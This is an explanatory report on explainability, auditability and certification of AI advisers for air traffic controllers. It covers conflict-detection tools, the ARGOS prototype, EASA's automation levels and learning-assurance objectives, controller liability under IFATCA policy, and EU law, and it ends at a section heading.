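# Explainability and auditability of AI decision support in air traffic control

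## What does an air traffic controller decide, and what do today's tools contribute?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart and gets them where they are going in good order. Controllers do this mostly by radio, using a radar display and a growing set of computer aids. Researchers and air traffic companies are now building AI tools to advise controllers on which instructions to give, and regulators have to decide what evidence to require before anyone uses such a tool on live traffic. Much of the debate concerns explainability and auditability. Explainability is a system's capacity to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a result came about. A system is auditable if an independent person can later reconstruct what it did and check that against its requirements. Understanding what either property means in practice requires knowing what the controller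 decides and how much of that decision software already supports.

### Keeping two aircraft apart

No one person could watch all the traffic over a busy country, so providers divide the airspace into sectors, each the responsibility of one controller or a small team. In a typical en-route team, which handles aircraft between airports, one controller watches the radar and talks to the pilots while a colleague plans ahead and deals with the neighbouring sectors. The team steers traffic with clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as a new level, heading or speed. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) count about 70 headings and 20 levels that a controller can choose from for a single aircraft in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*.

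The separation minimum in en-route airspace is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. A conflict is a predicted breach of that minimum.

Suppose two airliners are flying at the same level at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, on tracks that cross at right angles. One is 80 miles from the crossing point and the other is 88. The first gets there a minute ahead, and at their closest they are about 5.7 miles apart. That is legal, but only two-thirds of a mile above the 5-mile minimum, on a forecast ten minutes long. If a headwind slows the leading aircraft by 10 knots, they pass 4.4 miles apart, which breaches the minimum.

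When two aircraft are on crossing tracks, trainee controllers learn to clear one to descend 1,000 feet well before the tracks cross, rather than rely on turning one later if the gap closes. Once that aircraft has descended, a wrong wind forecast or a failed radio cannot bring the two together, as long as each holds its level. This is called ensured separation, which means the aircraft stay safely apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that it underlies all the technique taught to new controllers at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. In the paper's trials, instructors watched two prototype AI agents from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership. They saw no loss of separation in any exercise, but graded both agents unsatisfactory on safety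 because the agents had not always ensured separation. Checking a plan against a single best guess of the future shows only that the aircraft will probably miss each other, and a controller needs a plan that keeps them apart even if that guess is wrong.

The descent can also cause a problem at the sector boundary. Every aircraft enters and leaves the sector under an agreement with the neighbouring sector, which controllers call coordination. The agreement fixes a transfer point and a level. An aircraft that reaches the boundary 1,000 feet too low disrupts the next sector's plan, so the controller must either find a safe moment to climb it back in time or call that sector and renegotiate. The decision is therefore usually a short, timed sequence of instructions for several aircraft whose solutions interfere with each other.

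### Hours ahead and minutes ahead

All of that happens within minutes, whereas flow management happens hours earlier. Traffic managers compare expected demand with the capacity of sectors and airports, then delay departures or reroute flights so that no controller faces too many aircraft at once. A poor flow decision causes delays or overloads a controller, while a poor separation decision can cause a collision.

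The AI that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put into service in 2026 helps manage the flow of traffic. Its SMART tool combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, 2026). By November, the agency had taken an AI-powered system nationwide to cut delays (Broderick, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, 2026). In April 2026, Travel Tomorrow reported that US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had spoken of finding a "conflict" up to two hours before it happens. He meant a clash of schedules, but controllers use the word for two particular aircraft that are going to get too close.

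Some tasks fall in between. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs a centre at Maastricht that controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. EUROCONTROL (2026) reports that in 2025 the centre handled 27,000 requests to adjust the speed of aircraft bound for Heathrow, Gatwick, Amsterdam and Paris, so that they would spend less time circling in holding stacks. Each request gives a controller a specific action to consider, but its purpose is to manage the arrival queue. The controller still has to check whether slowing the aircraft would let another get too close behind it.

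### What the existing tools do

All the separation tools rely on trajectory prediction, which calculates where an aircraft will be over the coming minutes from its position, performance, clearances and the wind. American en-route controllers have a function called EDST for this. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, part of the agency's standing order to controllers, EDST derives each aircraft's expected path from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks, then compares the paths to predict conflicts. The FAA does not allow controllers to use a predicted position in place of a radar position, or to use the graphic display of predicted paths to separate aircraft.

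Uncertainty about wind and intent weakens the software's trajectory predictions. When a controller tells a pilot to fly a heading without saying where the detour ends, the software has no complete path to project. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) lists these open-ended clearances among the obstacles to planning by trajectory. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) notes that poorer predictions cause more false and missed alerts and so force a shorter prediction horizon. Pérez-Castán and colleagues use a 15-minute horizon in their work on a conflict tool for AWARE, a European research project.

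Medium-term conflict detection applies such predictions to the traffic in a controller's area. It warns of probable conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, according to *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025), an entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. This gives controllers time to plan. Some centres also have a tactical controller tool, which looks less far ahead and checks a chosen pair of aircraft or the clearance now in force. It automates calculations that controllers otherwise do in their heads. In an example from SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an aircraft 20 miles behind another but 60 knots faster closes by a mile every minute, so after 15 minutes only 5 miles remain.

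Short-term conflict alert is meant to catch conflicts that these other measures have missed. It looks only a minute or two ahead, and the FAA's *Section 13. Automation- En Route* instructs controllers to evaluate the reason for an alert without delay and take action. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, counts it as one layer of defence alongside procedures, flow control and medium-term detection. The federation's proposals aim to cut nuisance alerts and to stop centres from deactivating their safety nets, which suggests that centres tend to switch off systems that produce too many nuisance alerts.

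These detectors alert the controller to a problem but don't suggest a remedy. What-if probing lets controllers test a remedy they have in mind. They enter a possible clearance, and the computer recalculates the trajectory and checks it for conflicts before they issue the clearance to the pilot. iFACTS, which NATS introduced at its Swanwick centre at the end of 2011, lets controllers test options this way up to 18 minutes ahead. NATS credited it with an average 15% rise in UK airspace capacity in 2012, and with as much as 40% in some sectors. It still served only the London area operation in 2017, when NATS ordered a successor named FourSight (Aviation Today, 2017).

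The American counterpart was URET, the User Request Evaluation Tool, which the FAA installed in all 20 of its en-route centres. EDST now provides URET's functions. US controllers should make every effort to grant a pilot's request for a change if the trial plan shows no alerts, unless the change is likely to disrupt another sector.

Probing also has practical drawbacks, according to SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool*. In some centres it works only for level changes, it requires the controller to enter data twice, and showing old and new conflicts together can make the display too cluttered to read. The controller also has to come up with the idea to test and, if it fails, try another.

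### From checking an idea to proposing one

Software that proposes a plan is not new either. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the FAA, built a function that created and ranked several trial plans. Its engineers added the function to the URET prototype in 1998, but the operational version did not include it, as Hah and colleagues recount.

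Their own experiment tested a tool derived from it with 12 working controllers, in simulated sectors from the Kansas City centre, with traffic rising in each run from 30% to 150% of the sector's alert threshold. All 12 rated the advisories useful. They also had fewer short-range alerts when the advisories were available, which suggests that they were solving problems earlier. Workload did not change, and some controllers found the tool less useful when they were very busy, even though it was meant to help busy controllers. They had had little training on it, so the workload result may reflect unfamiliar menus more than the advice itself.

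Eastbound and westbound aircraft normally use different levels, but in that trial some of the "optimal" solutions put an aircraft at a level for the opposite direction. These solutions were free of conflict, but the controllers ignored them and lost time picking another level.

Sources disagree on whether current tools suggest what a controller should do. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. Taken literally, that is too strong, since SKYbrary's entry on conflict detection mentions that a tactical controller tool may include a suggestion for turning one or both aircraft. The eATM Portal's *Enhanced ATC System Support to the Tactical Controller*, part of Europe's planning material, covers displays of which levels are free and which are occupied, which already give the controller much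 of the solution. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say that conventional tools do issue resolution advice, but that controllers cannot see the reasoning behind it. There are also "what-else" tools, which check alternatives that the controller has not asked about. *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's air traffic research, rates a package with such a tool as ready for industrialisation, though this does not show that the package is in use.

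Software that works out a plan for the sector's traffic and recommends it to the controller still seems to be at the research stage. ENAC, the French civil aviation university, has hosted trials of a program that ranks the conflict-free solutions produced by another program. NATS (2026) reports that prototyping was a central theme when European air traffic control providers met at Swanwick in 2026 to compare automation tools.

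### ARGOS, and the step from advice to action

Carvell and colleagues name ARGOS, a prototype from the Maastricht centre, as the closest to an exception. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system is meant to show the controller the set of conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones. In certain conditions, such as night traffic, it would carry them out itself.

A tool that only predicts leaves the choice with the controller. An advisory tool makes a choice that the controller can reject, and a tool that acts also issues the clearance. The difference between advising and acting can be small. Pérez-Castán and colleagues define an advisory mode and an execution mode for their tool, matching two of the levels of AI that Europe's aviation regulator uses. In execution mode, the controller has a set time, initially 30 seconds, to accept or reject a manoeuvre that the software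 will then carry out, and responsibility formally stays with the controller.

Hendrickx's 2023 slides, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, describe Maastricht's choice to introduce full automation early, but only for simple traffic, and to give controllers decision support in complex cases. The rules are easy to read. ARGOS should try a direct route to the exit point, climb aircraft as soon as possible, bring them down as late as possible and keep them inside the sector. The required distance between aircraft grows with the prediction time, from 5 miles now to 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. This margin would have caught the crossing pair described earlier, because their predicted distance of 5.7 miles is well below the 8 miles required eight minutes before the crossing. A wider margin makes a breach less likely but does not ensure separation,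 whereas a level change rules out a breach for as long as both aircraft hold their levels.

Carvell and colleagues class the methods in ARGOS as heuristics rather than state-of-the-art AI. That seems fair for how ARGOS picks solutions, although Hendrickx also lists machine-learned estimates of climb rates and speeds, which would feed the predictions. ARGOS was not in operation when Carvell and colleagues wrote, and in the same month the director of the Maastricht centre still described automation as a technology to explore.

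If learned components take over more of the work, it matters what a person can inspect. Kent and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which software learns to control simulated traffic by trial and error, typically produces a black-box model, whose output people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot usefully read. Lookahead means simulating the traffic forward under a candidate plan before acting on it. A person can then check the predicted paths and the distances between them, even when the method that proposed the plan is hard to follow.

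Putting any of these tools into service requires certification, which can mean an authority's approval of a piece of equipment or of a change to how people, procedures and equipment work together at a particular centre. The operation can change even when the software does not, for example when a centre moves a conflict probe from the planner's desk to the radar position, where the traffic is only minutes away. Hendrickx intended to take ARGOS through the existing certification process, and expected legal liability to shift from individual operators towards organisations and producers.

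## Who has to understand an AI adviser, and for what purpose?

Suppose the two airliners on crossing tracks in the earlier example are both at flight level 350, roughly 35,000 feet, and an AI adviser recommends that the second descend to flight level 330. That would ensure separation and avoid stopping at level 340, which normally carries traffic in the opposite direction. The controller who has to speak to the pilot might want that advice explained, as might the engineer who maintains the tool, the official who decides whether a centre may use it and, if something goes wrong, the investigator.

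In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the people who need explanations into two groups. Controllers and their supervisors need "operational" explainability, which helps them use the system's results. Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators need a deeper view of the design. But those three do quite different jobs, and an explanation that satisfies one can be useless to another.

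### One clearance, four audiences

The controller has to decide whether to give this instruction to this pilot now, with perhaps only seconds to do it. Even the execution mode that Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe starts with a limit of 30 seconds. The controller mostly needs to know about the traffic: which aircraft the descent is meant to avoid, whether anything is at level 330 or in the way at 340, and whether the flight can still reach the level agreed with the next sector. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, Spanish controllers who tried a conflict tool gave a similar list: the flights involved, the time left, the predicted separation, the best solution and the point where the aircraft resumes its planned route.

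EASA asks for concise explanations when time is critical, but elsewhere in the same document it says real-time explanations are unnecessary in such cases. Either way, users have to gain much of their understanding beforehand. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system in training and later apply to its advice. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) recommends giving controllers information during quieter periods with no conflict to solve.

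An engineer looking for faults wants to know what produced "330", and has days to find out. They can rerun the case with the other airliner removed. If the tool still recommends the descent, it was responding to something else, perhaps a habit of the controllers whose past clearances it learned from. They can also change the call signs, which should make no difference, or the wind, which might. A useful answer identifies a cause that someone can fix, such as stale wind data, a poor trajectory prediction or a skewed training set. Finding it takes information about the data, the model's internal operations and how its inputs relate to its outputs, all of which *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance* lists as developers' needs.

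A certifier has months to judge whether the tool's advice is acceptable throughout its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed and approved to work. A convincing account of this one descent is weak evidence about the many others the tool will advise on. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic. Here that would include asking whether a busy controller could spot a wrong "330" in the time available. The certifier's answer therefore takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

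Suppose the controller accepted the advice, and on the way down the aircraft passed too close to another at level 340. The investigator also has months, but can't go back and look at the screen. They need to know what positions and winds the tool had, which version was running, what it displayed, and when the controller accepted. EASA wants recordings good enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and to show where communication between the system and its user broke down. A new explanation from a model that the developer has since updated wouldn't establish any of these facts. Official safety investigations aim to prevent the next accident and do not assign blame, but a judicial inquiry into the same event may well be looking for someone to hold responsible.

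### Four words, used in different ways

Interpretability is stricter than explainability because it requires that a person be able to read the system's own working steps. If a neural network proposes level 330 and a second program then lists the aircraft that seem to have mattered, the controller has an explanation, but the network is no more interpretable than before. A rule that sends the later of two conflicting aircraft down to the next free level for its direction is interpretable, because anyone can follow its steps from level 350 to level 330.

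Transparency usually covers more than explainability or auditability. EASA adopts a European Union checklist that divides it into traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. Auditability depends heavily on records. A centre that stores every input, output and software version can reconstruct what a black-box model did and check the result against the separation minimum. Without a log, it can't reconstruct what a system did, even if the system's rules are perfectly readable. EASA's own definition of auditability, however, emphasises whether assessors can examine the learning algorithms, data and design processes, though EASA adds that logging helps.

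Researchers in air traffic control don't agree on what transparency, explainability and interpretability mean. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) treat transparency as the sum of explainability (how an agent makes a decision) and interpretability (why it makes it). They highlighted the aircraft that constrained the agent's choice to show how it decided, and displayed the agent's plan to show why. Many readers would swap those labels, since an aircraft in the way looks like a reason for descending.

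Valle and colleagues use explainability to include why a system preferred one decision over another. They treat transparency as a further step, the ability to present explanations so that people with different expertise can follow them. They describe their conflict tool as transparent, although it had no separate component for explaining its instructions. It showed the predicted conflict and a ranked list of clearances. When they report that controllers needed little explanation, they mean little beyond that display, part of which Procter and colleagues would count as explainability.

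### Does responsibility require a readable tool?

Call a tool legible if its user can read enough of the grounds for its advice to judge it. The usual case for legibility runs as follows:

1. The controller remains responsible for the clearance.
2. A person can be responsible for acting on advice only if they are able to detect bad advice.
3. Detecting bad advice takes more than seeing the output.
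4. Testing cannot cover every situation, so some bad advice will reach the controller.

If all of that is right, a tool that says only "descend to flight level 330" is unacceptable, however well it performs on average.

The controller remains responsible largely because of policy, which can change. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) quotes the federation's standing position that AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (air traffic control officer). But under the same policy, the controller's responsibility should shrink as automation increases and their ability to intervene falls. As noted in the previous section, Hendrickx expected liability to move towards organisations and producers. IFATCA accepts that each state's legal system ultimately decides who is liable.

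Controllers may also face more liability for rejecting an automated system's advice than for following it. IFATCA's policy is that controllers are not responsible when the system's resolution advice leads to a loss of separation, but it expects that a controller who rejected the advice would almost certainly be liable in practice if separation were lost anyway. A controller who doubts level 330 then has a personal reason to accept it. If the tool showed which aircraft it had taken into account, a missing one would give the controller a defensible reason to refuse.

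The link between responsibility for errors and the ability to detect them is hard to reject as a claim about fairness. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for errors from opaque automation whose design and validation they cannot influence. That complaint could be met by making the tool understandable or by moving responsibility to whoever designed, approved or bought it. IFATCA asks for some of both.

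Controllers also rely on things they cannot check. Nobody expects them to detect a subtle error in a radar position, and IFATCA's policy excuses them for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not verify. Unlike a radar position, which is a measurement, an AI adviser's "descend to flight level 330" is a judgement that the controller is licensed to make, so the fairness argument has more force for AI advice than for radar.

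Whether a controller can detect bad advice from the output alone depends on the advice. A competent controller can see on the radar display that flight levels 340 and 330 are clear and approve a descent without knowing anything about the software, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The instruction alone is less useful when it is part of a plan for six aircraft. Level 330 may be safe only because the plan has a third flight turning two minutes later, and a controller who doesn't know about the turn can't judge the descent. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that controllers in a project called MAHALO were reluctant to act on the system's outputs without first inspecting them.

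Procter and colleagues give an example of what inspection can add. Controllers watching a rule-based agent called Hawk saw from the display that it was treating one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed the gap closes by a mile every five minutes, and the controllers dismissed it as "basically nothing". They might have noticed an over-cautious clearance without the display, but the display let them work out the cause and so predict when the agent would do it again. The display helped by giving them information about traffic, so the example does not show that a controller must be able to read the algorithm.

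Testing can't cover every traffic situation. There are about ten trillion ways to assign levels to ten aircraft with 20 available levels each, even before headings, speeds or the wind vary. Conventional software and people can't be tested in every situation either, and statistical testing doesn't require it. EASA's 2026 paper raises two concerns more specific to machine learning. Developers may struggle to describe a machine-learning system's behaviour fully through requirements, which is how they describe conventional systems, and the system may be sensitive to changes in the operating context.

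So some bad advice will probably get through, and the centre needs a safeguard, but it need not be a controller reading explanations. An independent conflict probe could check level 330 faster, and a regulator might accept other kinds of evidence. The controller may even be a poor choice for catching very rare errors, since people who seldom need to intervene lose practice at it. EASA's paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

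As long as controllers are responsible for the clearance, the argument supports a fairly modest requirement that they be able to see the traffic and planned steps on which the advice depends. It gives much less support to showing them the model's inner workings. Engineers or certifiers may need to see those, but for different reasons.

### Human controllers can't fully explain themselves either

An experienced controller may choose flight level 330 because the traffic picture "looked wrong", and struggle to explain further. Any reasons they give afterwards may be a tidied-up version of how they decided. If regulators license controllers who can't fully explain their decisions, it seems unfair to demand a complete explanation from software.

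The usual reply is that controllers are trained, examined and able to answer questions. IFATCA's 2025 paper cites the competency framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which lists observable behaviours such as verifying the nature of an emergency and prioritising actions by urgency. IFATCA policy also calls for a refresher course at least once a year. Controllers are normally examined for particular airspace. IFATCA (2025) describes a "system-based" licence, which would leave out local knowledge, as a next-generation concept.

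Training and examination are only a partial reply, because assessors judge a controller mainly by conduct and can judge software the same way. Instructors have already graded Project Bluebird's agents. It is harder for software to match a controller's ability to answer questions. A colleague can ask "why not 340?", hear that it carries opposite-direction traffic, and point out that there is none today. Procter and colleagues also stress that controllers make sense of an agent through understandings they share as members of a profession. Those understandings let one controller guess what another is trying to do without asking. Software may fail in ways that no colleague would, and if every sector runs the same version, one hidden fault can appear in all of them.

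The objection therefore defeats the demand for complete explanation, but it is weaker against the demand that someone be able to question advice and get an answer relevant to the decision. A tool could provide such an answer by showing what would happen at level 340 instead.

### What the controllers' federation wants

IFATCA has an interest in protecting jobs as well as safety, and its 2025 paper lists possible job losses among the effects of automation. The federation says controllers need to understand an AI system's recommendations but do not want training in how to program it. It says they currently receive no formal training on AI, and it leaves open how much they should learn about topics such as overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to perform well on new cases.

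IFATCA is more insistent that controllers take part in design. It wants them involved from the start, including in the discussion of whether a tool is needed at all, and complains that developers often bring them in only at the simulator stage. It says that, until liability is settled, controllers should be free not to use an AI tool. The 2025 paper also proposed adding to the federation's policy that controllers must know their roles and duties, and that accountability for decisions must be clearly defined.

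IFATCA's standing policy is that AI should only support decisions, and that controllers' responsibility should decrease as automation rises. There would be little need for the rule on responsibility if AI only ever supported decisions. The rule makes more sense as a fallback in case providers go further than IFATCA would like, and IFATCA expects a major push to deploy AI tools for efficiency.

The 2026 report recommends that designers and certifiers treat the tool, the controllers and their procedures as one joint system. Automation should provide recommendations and explanations while controllers stay actively involved, so that they can take over when it fails or misleads them. The working group also suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in separating aircraft, and sees more potential in better predictions and in processing voice and images. On fading skills, the 2025 paper says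 that if a provider doesn't train controllers to work without a tool they have come to rely on, it should cut traffic to what they can still handle when the tool fails.

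## What does Europe's regulator ask developers to explain?

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning contains its fullest list of what developers must be able to explain, but no law requires anyone to follow it. The paper is an early view of the rules EASA expects to write, and EASA warns that following the guidance does not guarantee approval. However, EASA can apply the guidance to a particular certification project. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA was already doing this with its concept papers. It used special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the ordinary rules do not fully cover.

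### What the law requires today

The EU's AI Act, a general law passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A high-risk system must also be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. These requirements do not apply directly to aviation equipment. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amended Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the aviation safety regulation that gives EASA its powers. The European Commission must now take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. A company building a conflict tool will therefore be affected only once the aviation rules change. The phrase "take into account" also leaves the Commission some room to adapt the requirements.

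Article 108 originally covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026 the EU used an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to extend it to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including two on the licensing and training of controllers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, explains that lawmakers called the change a technical correction and left aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

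The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The requirements will reach a conflict adviser through aviation rules that have their own timetable, so neither date is a deadline for it.

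For now, an AI adviser needs the same approvals as any other ground system. Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1768, some equipment needs a certificate from EASA, some needs a declaration of compliance by the organisation that designed it, and the rest needs only a less formal statement of compliance. Equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft needs the certificate, and a conflict-resolution adviser would almost certainly count. Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 covers the approval of the companies that design or produce the equipment.

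The centre must then show that it can use the tool safely. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a new tool is a change to a "functional system" of procedures, people and equipment, and the air traffic service provider must assess the safety of the whole change. The assessment must allow for uncertainty in the provider's risk estimate. That uncertainty could be large for a machine-learning system with little operational history.

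EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, lists all three regulations among the laws that EASA intends to amend for AI. EASA has separately proposed an update to the detailed specifications for ground equipment, which the summary of its *NPA 2025-10* (2025) presents as regular maintenance, without mentioning AI. Until AI-specific rules arrive, developers have the general rules and the concept paper to work from.

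### How much the software may decide

In its concept paper, EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they take from the user. The climb-rate example in the table is one of EASA's own use cases, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Estimating how fast an aircraft will climb |
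| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Listing clearances that would resolve a conflict |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the user keeps full authority | Sending the clearance that the controller has picked to the aircraft by data link |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself under supervision, and shares out tasks with the user as things change | Handling aircraft in level flight while the controller handles climbs and descents, and swapping flights when one side gets busy |
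| 3A | Decides and acts, with a user who steps in when alerted | Running a quiet sector at night and alerting a controller to trouble |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Running a sector without a controller |

In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA added a Level 0 below these, for AI that processes information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision.

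The adviser that recommends a descent to flight level 330 is Level 1B. EASA counts even a single suggestion as decision support if the user can accept or amend it.

The boundary between Level 1 and Level 2A is less clear. If the controller clicks "accept" and the software sends the clearance, the system could fit either level. EASA says in one place that the user carries out every action at Level 1, but in another that some automatic action is possible at Level 1 and does not affect the classification. Its description of Level 2A also includes software that carries out a decision the user has made. A developer in doubt has to assume the higher level.

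EASA sets a system's level by its highest capability. A machine-learned tool that switched between advising and acting, as ARGOS is meant to, would therefore have to meet the objectives for acting even while it was only advising.

EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 2B, this position is harder to defend because EASA's own table gives the user only "partial" authority, and it is difficult to reconcile with IFATCA's policy on responsibility. EASA would presumably answer that the Level 2B user can still intervene in every action, but a controller supervising a dozen automated clearances may not have time to judge each one.

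### Learning assurance

Engineers can trace each part of conventional aviation software back to a written requirement, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data and how it was trained. No line of its code contains a rule such as "avoid stopping at flight level 340", so checking the code establishes much less about how the network will behave.

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, perform well on new data (generalisation) and cope with all foreseeable conditions (robustness). EASA wants the risk to be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system.

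Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W, because the developer has to verify the model once after training and again after converting it to run on the operational computers. For the level 330 adviser, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Write the requirements and define the operational design domain, for example which sectors, traffic densities and winds the tool has to handle.
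2. Collect, label and prepare traffic data that represent this domain, then divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the model, and verify it on traffic that it did not learn from.
4. Convert the trained model into the version that will run at the centre, and verify that version on its own hardware.
5. Check that the earlier data and learning checks were themselves sound, and that the finished component meets the requirements from step 1.

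Training data for a conflict adviser is hard to label. A photograph of a runway either shows an aircraft on it or doesn't, but two converging airliners may have a dozen safe clearances, and the historical record contains only the one the controller chose. If the developer treats that clearance as the correct answer, the model may learn a local habit instead of a requirement.

EASA also sets out which work a developer must repeat when an approved model changes. If the developer installs the same model elsewhere for the same purpose, EASA expects no change to the training, but the developer must re-examine the boundaries of the operational design domain, the data, and most of the explainability objectives. This seems right for an air traffic tool, since a model trained for Belgian airspace might encounter different winds, routes and agreements with neighbouring sectors in another location.

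EASA does not accept explanations as a substitute for learning assurance, and it calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that such assurance provides. A clear account of why the tool chose flight level 330 is of little use if nobody knows how often the tool is wrong. But EASA also recognises that the W-shaped learning assurance process may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model, so it has separate objectives for explainability.

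### What engineers and investigators should be able to find out

Nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover explanations for people other than the controller. The developer should list these people, with their roles and expected expertise (EXP-01), and state what each of them needs explained (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour.

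Under EXP-03, EASA asks developers to document methods that meet those needs. A method can explain the model as a whole or a single output, such as "descend to flight level 330". The methods EASA suggests come mostly from image recognition. They include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. EASA says the list is only illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques. A developer of a conflict adviser therefore has no ready-made method and would have to persuade EASA that the one it chooses suits traffic data.

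EXP-04 requires the system to be able to indicate how much confidence to place in its output, based on actual measurements or a calculation of the uncertainty. For the crossing airliners in the first section, a display that gave only the predicted distance of 5.7 miles would not show how easily a headwind could bring them closer than the minimum.

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated. If a tool gives 95% confidence to a thousand pieces of advice, about 950 of them should be sound. The developer also has to say what "sound" means. A model trained on past clearances may be estimating the probability that a controller would have chosen the same clearance, rather than the probability that the aircraft stay 5 miles apart.

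EXP-05 to EXP-07 require the system to check, while in use, that its inputs lie within the operational design domain, its outputs stay within the expected performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. For example, if the developer approved the adviser for 15 aircraft in a sector and there are now 22, the people relying on it need to know. EXP-08 and EXP-09 cover recording the results of these checks and other data an investigator would need.

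The paper also sets objectives for "surrogate" models, which are learned approximations of slower, more detailed simulations. An adviser might use one to predict thousands of possible flight paths quickly. EASA asks the developer to establish how accurate the original simulation is, then identify and reduce the uncertainty the approximation adds. A surrogate that replaces the detailed model should be as accurate as that model, or the developer has to compensate for the difference. This precaution is sensible because a readable plan can still rest on a poor prediction.

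### What the controller should be able to see

EASA's definition of explainability also requires explanations to have the right level of detail and to come at the right time. Its objectives for explanations given during operation set design tasks for each part of the definition.

The developer first decides which outputs the user needs explained. A recommended descent probably needs an explanation, while a reordered list of flights may not. Any explanation has to be clear and unambiguous.

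The explanation has to help the user judge whether the advice is appropriate. For the descent to level 330, a developer could start from the controller's questions in the previous section and mark on the display where the tracks cross and where the aircraft has to start climbing again for the next sector. The explanation could also mention any trade-off, such as using a lower cruising level to avoid turning a third flight.

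The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the task, the situation and the user's expertise. If users can customise the display, they should also be able to adjust the amount of detail. A planner looking 15 minutes ahead might want to see the alternatives that the tool rejected, while the colleague talking to pilots might want only the conflicting aircraft and the flight level.

The developer has to decide when the explanation appears, based on the urgency of the situation and the user's needs. The user should also be able to ask for more. EASA's remarks on time-critical advice conflict, but one workable reading is that the essential facts should appear with the advice, longer explanations should wait until the controller asks, and training should cover the rest.

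The explanation also has to be valid. This may be the hardest operational objective to satisfy, because a convincing display can give the wrong reason for a recommendation. Suppose the screen highlights the other airliner, but the model recommended the descent because controllers in its training data usually descended flights at that point. The conflict is real and the clearance may be safe, but the explanation is wrong. The controller would learn to expect this advice whenever two tracks cross, and the tool might not give it in a sector where controllers had no such habit. Rerunning the case without the other airliner, as described earlier, would expose the error.

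The remaining objectives cover situations in which the system may be unreliable. Training has to cover what users should do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its design domain. The system also has to warn them of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act. For example, a controller who has been relying on the system needs a clear warning before the traffic becomes too complex for it.

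None of this requires a developer to show the controller the model's inner workings or a simulation of future traffic. A simulated plan would conveniently present most of the content just described, but a developer could also make a good case for a tool that showed the conflicting aircraft, the free levels and a reliable confidence figure.

EASA asks developers to involve users in planning, design, validation and approval, and to document that involvement. This would meet much of what IFATCA wants.

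### How the demands grow

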